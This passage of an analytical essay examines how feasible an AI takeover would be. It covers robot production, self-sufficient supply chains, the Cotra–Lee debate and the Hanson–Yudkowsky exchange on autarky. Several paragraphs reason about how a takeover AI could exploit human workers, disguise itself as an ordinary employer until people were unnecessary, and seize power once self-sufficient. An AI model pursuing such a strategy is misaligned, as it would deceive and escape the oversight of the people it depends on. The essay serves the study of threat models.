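Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall very low while robots still needed any human help, because the work is so spread out. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the job that the robot can't. People also climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a million such sites each needed one hour of human work a day, that would be only enough work for 125,000 people on eight-hour shifts, but it would take a million people if nobody could travel between sites.

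Lee's point means the leverage would last longer than the amount of remaining work suggests. But an AI in power could use that time to build better robots, or simply rearrange the sites, and each improvement would leave fewer people with work to withhold. The objection is therefore a good reason to think an early takeover would be fragile, but a weaker reason to think one could not happen, especially if the AI made itself look like an ordinary employer until it no longer needed to.

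### Surviving with nobody left

An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on them would also destroy itself, which is why Cotra uses self-sufficiency as a milestone. Her definition requires a population of AI systems and their machines to be able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The systems need the physical means as well as the knowledge, so an AI that knew how to run a power station would not count if people still ran all the power stations and no robots were in place to take over.

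She describes the work in stages. At first the AIs would have to keep the electricity on and repair or replace whatever wore out. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for them. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials when the old ones ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Hanson's argument about rare cases applies fully here, since no human would be available to deal with anything the AIs had missed.

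In January 2026, Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In the debate, Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra said that firms were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though the robots were not very useful yet. She suspects that the main problem is their software. If so, better software could make many existing robots useful at about the same time. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just the right force, which is much harder for a robot than dancing.

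Lee is even more concerned about durability. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. The effect on scale is easy to calculate:

robots in use = robots made per week × weeks that each one lasts

To keep 100 million robots in use, factories would have to make about 190,000 a week if each lasted ten years, and make or completely repair 100 million a week if each lasted only a week.

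Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots. Steady doubling would take roughly that long. If firms made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made ten million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. If production tripled every year, they would reach 100 million in nine. Cotra's forecast is therefore consistent with fairly ordinary industrial growth if ten million robots are enough and their quality improves in time, but it requires faster growth if more robots are needed.

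The record of machines in public places favours Lee. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and the rest took much longer than people expected. Forecasters have generally underestimated how fast AI software would improve and overestimated how fast robots that have to work in streets would. Cotra is betting that progress in software will speed up progress in robotics.

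They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have never written down. Lee imagined everybody in the semiconductor industry vanishing but their machines and textbooks remaining. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replied that firms might already have trained AI on that knowledge by the time of a takeover, because automating the work would be profitable. Alternatively, AI might have become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

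Lee questioned how profitable it would be to replace the people working in chip factories. He expected that firms had already automated most of the routine work, leaving people mainly to fix machines. Replacing them would save their salaries but might not make a factory much faster. Cotra replied that AI companies were already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, so anything that helped it expand would be very valuable. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that expansion was limited by a shortage of expertise that is hard to write down and move abroad.

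Much of Lee's case is about cost, which matters less to an AI that has taken power than to firms. Firms will not build robots that cost more than the workers they replace, so cost limits how quickly the market would make AI self-sufficient. But an AI that already ruled people could order them to build robots at a loss. It could therefore become self-sufficient more easily than an AI that had to wait for the market, and forecasts of ordinary automation may put that point too late.

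Cotra also would not rule out a takeover without humanoid robots. A very intelligent AI might direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee thought this might take decades of new science. This route is the most speculative part of the debate and the hardest to set limits on, because nobody could see it coming from trends in robot production.

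### Robots that build robots

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) try to estimate how fast industry could grow once it no longer needed human labour. Past machines needed people to work alongside them, so adding more machines brought less and less benefit. If AI and dextrous robots could do nearly all skilled work, factories could produce the robots, power plants and chips for more factories, and the need for human workers would no longer limit growth.

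One of their calculations is of how quickly a robot would pay for itself. The robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker on $50,000 a year. Because it works almost around the clock, with no holidays, they count it as five such workers:

annual return = (5 × $50,000 − $25,000 running costs) / $100,000 = 225%

The robot pays for itself in just over five months. If its owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots could double about every six months.

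Robot prices should fall as well. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper each time total production doubled. If robots got cheaper at the same rate while production rose 100,000-fold, from about 10,000 a year to a billion, their price would fall by 97.5%, to about $2,500.

Building factories takes longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that an automated factory needs two years to build another, and that three quarters of the factories are doing this at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in ten months, so two years is not especially fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite fruit flies as evidence that much higher speeds are physically possible, since the flies have brains, limbs and digestion and can double their mass in less than a week.

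Lee's doubts matter a lot to the payback calculation. If breakdowns and clumsiness mean the robot does only half as much as an ordinary worker, it earns $25,000 a year, which just covers its running costs, so it never pays for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, though improving rapidly. Their figures show what capable robots could do to an economy, but they aren't evidence of when robots will become that capable.

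They also expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots. AI systems could design those robots and manage the people who made them. This resembles an AI ruling people who still work, except that these workers may be willing employees of a firm that people own. The fast growth comes after human workers are no longer necessary, so an observer who waited for it before worrying about control might be too late.

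### The dream of self-sufficiency

Robots that build robots would also need materials, parts and tools from thousands of other industries. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that people who think about the future consistently underestimate this kind of dependence. He suggested that the idea of autarky, or self-sufficiency, comes naturally to us because our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. Modern people are rich because they gave that up. Towns, and later whole countries, specialised and traded, and the gains far exceeded the cost of moving goods.

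One of Hanson's examples was "genie nanotech", a factory the size of a refrigerator that could build almost anything, including another such factory, from a few simple chemicals. By his figures, manufacturing was about 15% of the economy and its physical equipment about 5%. Precise control of atoms would only make the equipment cheap. To make the rest cheap, somebody would also have to automate all the quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, and fit it all in one box. Hanson argued that these supporting functions would be harder than the core function, the precise machine.

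He raised the same objection to the idea that a small group could suddenly outgrow the world. The group would need a technology whose progress depended only on advances in its own field, and he thought no such technology had appeared yet.

Yudkowsky nearly agreed about the past but drew a different lesson for the future. He had argued in *Engelbart* that a group can improve itself explosively only if it brings as much of the process as possible inside, since it cannot improve what others do for it. In his next post, *Total Nano Domination*, he imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. He thought even the Soviet Union could not have used it to take over the world, because it could not have made more computers like it without the chip industry. The owner of a factory that could copy itself, and came with a library of designs for weapons and power generators, would not face that limit,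 having "swallowed" the supply chain.

He did not expect self-copying factories to arrive all at once. A factory might make 25% of itself, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If several countries were making this progress at the same time, none might ever get a sudden military advantage.

The arithmetic explains why gradual progress towards self-copying could still end in an abrupt change. If a factory makes a share f of itself and buys the rest, the money that once bought one whole factory now pays for the outside parts of

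1 / (1 − f) factories

That is two at 50%, ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%. Until f reaches 100%, whoever sells the last chip can stop the expansion. A small final improvement then ends the owner's dependence on the seller. An AI becoming self-sufficient would go through the same change, with people in the seller's position.

Hanson replied the same day by posting extracts from his old essay. In the comments, Yudkowsky guessed that automation would increase over time without any sudden leap to a fully automated system, and Hanson agreed. But he added that high automation need not mean local production, because different groups might each automate one part of the process and send physical goods to the others.

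Much of the later discussion misses the distinction between a population of AI systems being self-sufficient and a single system being so. Cotra's definition concerds the whole population, which could be self-sufficient even if each system depended on thousands of others, just as people do now. No single system could then take over merely because humans had become unnecessary. It would have to defeat the other systems or get them to cooperate. Yudkowsky did not find this reassuring, since he thought several AIs might make a bargain with each other that excluded humanity.

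They also disagreed about why an AI would stop trading with people. In his next post, Hanson wrote that people can describe any big new technology as a total war, and that describing it this way makes war more likely. Most competition takes place within a system of law and property, where the winners seldom hurt the losers much. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI with hostile aims and a decisive lead could get, say, 10 units of what it valued by trading and 1,000 by taking over, it would take over. Both points are sound, but Yudkowsky's numbers apply only if the AI no longer needs people. While it still needs them, it could lose what it gains from trade by trying to seize everything, which gives it a reason to keep the peace.

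Hanson's argument is also mainly about what people will choose. He conceded that self-sufficiency is physically possible and asked whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. A firm would seldom give up much efficiency to be independent, but an AI that expected people to switch it off might give up a great deal.

### Industries that serve only people

A world without people would need no pharmacies, hospitals, schools, restaurants, clothes shops or homes, and hardly any farms. What Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as hospitality and customer support, would disappear along with its customers. The removal argument is strongest here because whole industries would go at once, including many that depend on work that is hard to automate, such as calming a frightened patient or looking after a toddler.

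Household spending makes up most of American output, but a takeover could skip only part of the work behind it, because much of that spending goes on things that machines need too, such as electricity, roads, steel and computers. Clara Collier, the editor who hosted the Asterisk debate, pointed out that the industries that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Chip factories need lenses, gases, pumps and very clean water, and each of those has its own suppliers. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would have to do most of this work, much as language models learned to program, converse and write essays at about the same time. She does not expect anyone to automate thousands of small industries one by one.

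Dropping some industries would also make it harder to supply the rest, and Hanson's essay helps to explain why. Specialists depend on large markets. A firm that makes an unusual valve may stay in business because hospitals, breweries and chip factories all buy it. Without the hospitals and breweries, the AIs would have to make that valve for the chip factories alone, in small numbers and probably less well. They might redesign the factories to use ordinary valves, much as Lee suggested people could fit machines with bigger knobs for clumsy robots. But each redesign takes work and could remove a feature that matters only once in ten years.

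An AI takeover would still require mining, energy, transport, construction, chemicals, precision manufacturing and the repair of equipment in all of these industries, even if AI could skip some other human work. It would also have to solve unfamiliar problems without human help. Many narrow tools might do most of this work, but some system would have to handle the exceptions, and it would need both general thinking and general physical skills.

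An AI that ruled living people could not shorten the list of necessary work nearly as much. Its miners and engineers would need food, homes and medicine, and some would need schools for their children. It could close the theatres but would have to keep the pharmacies open, though people could still run them.
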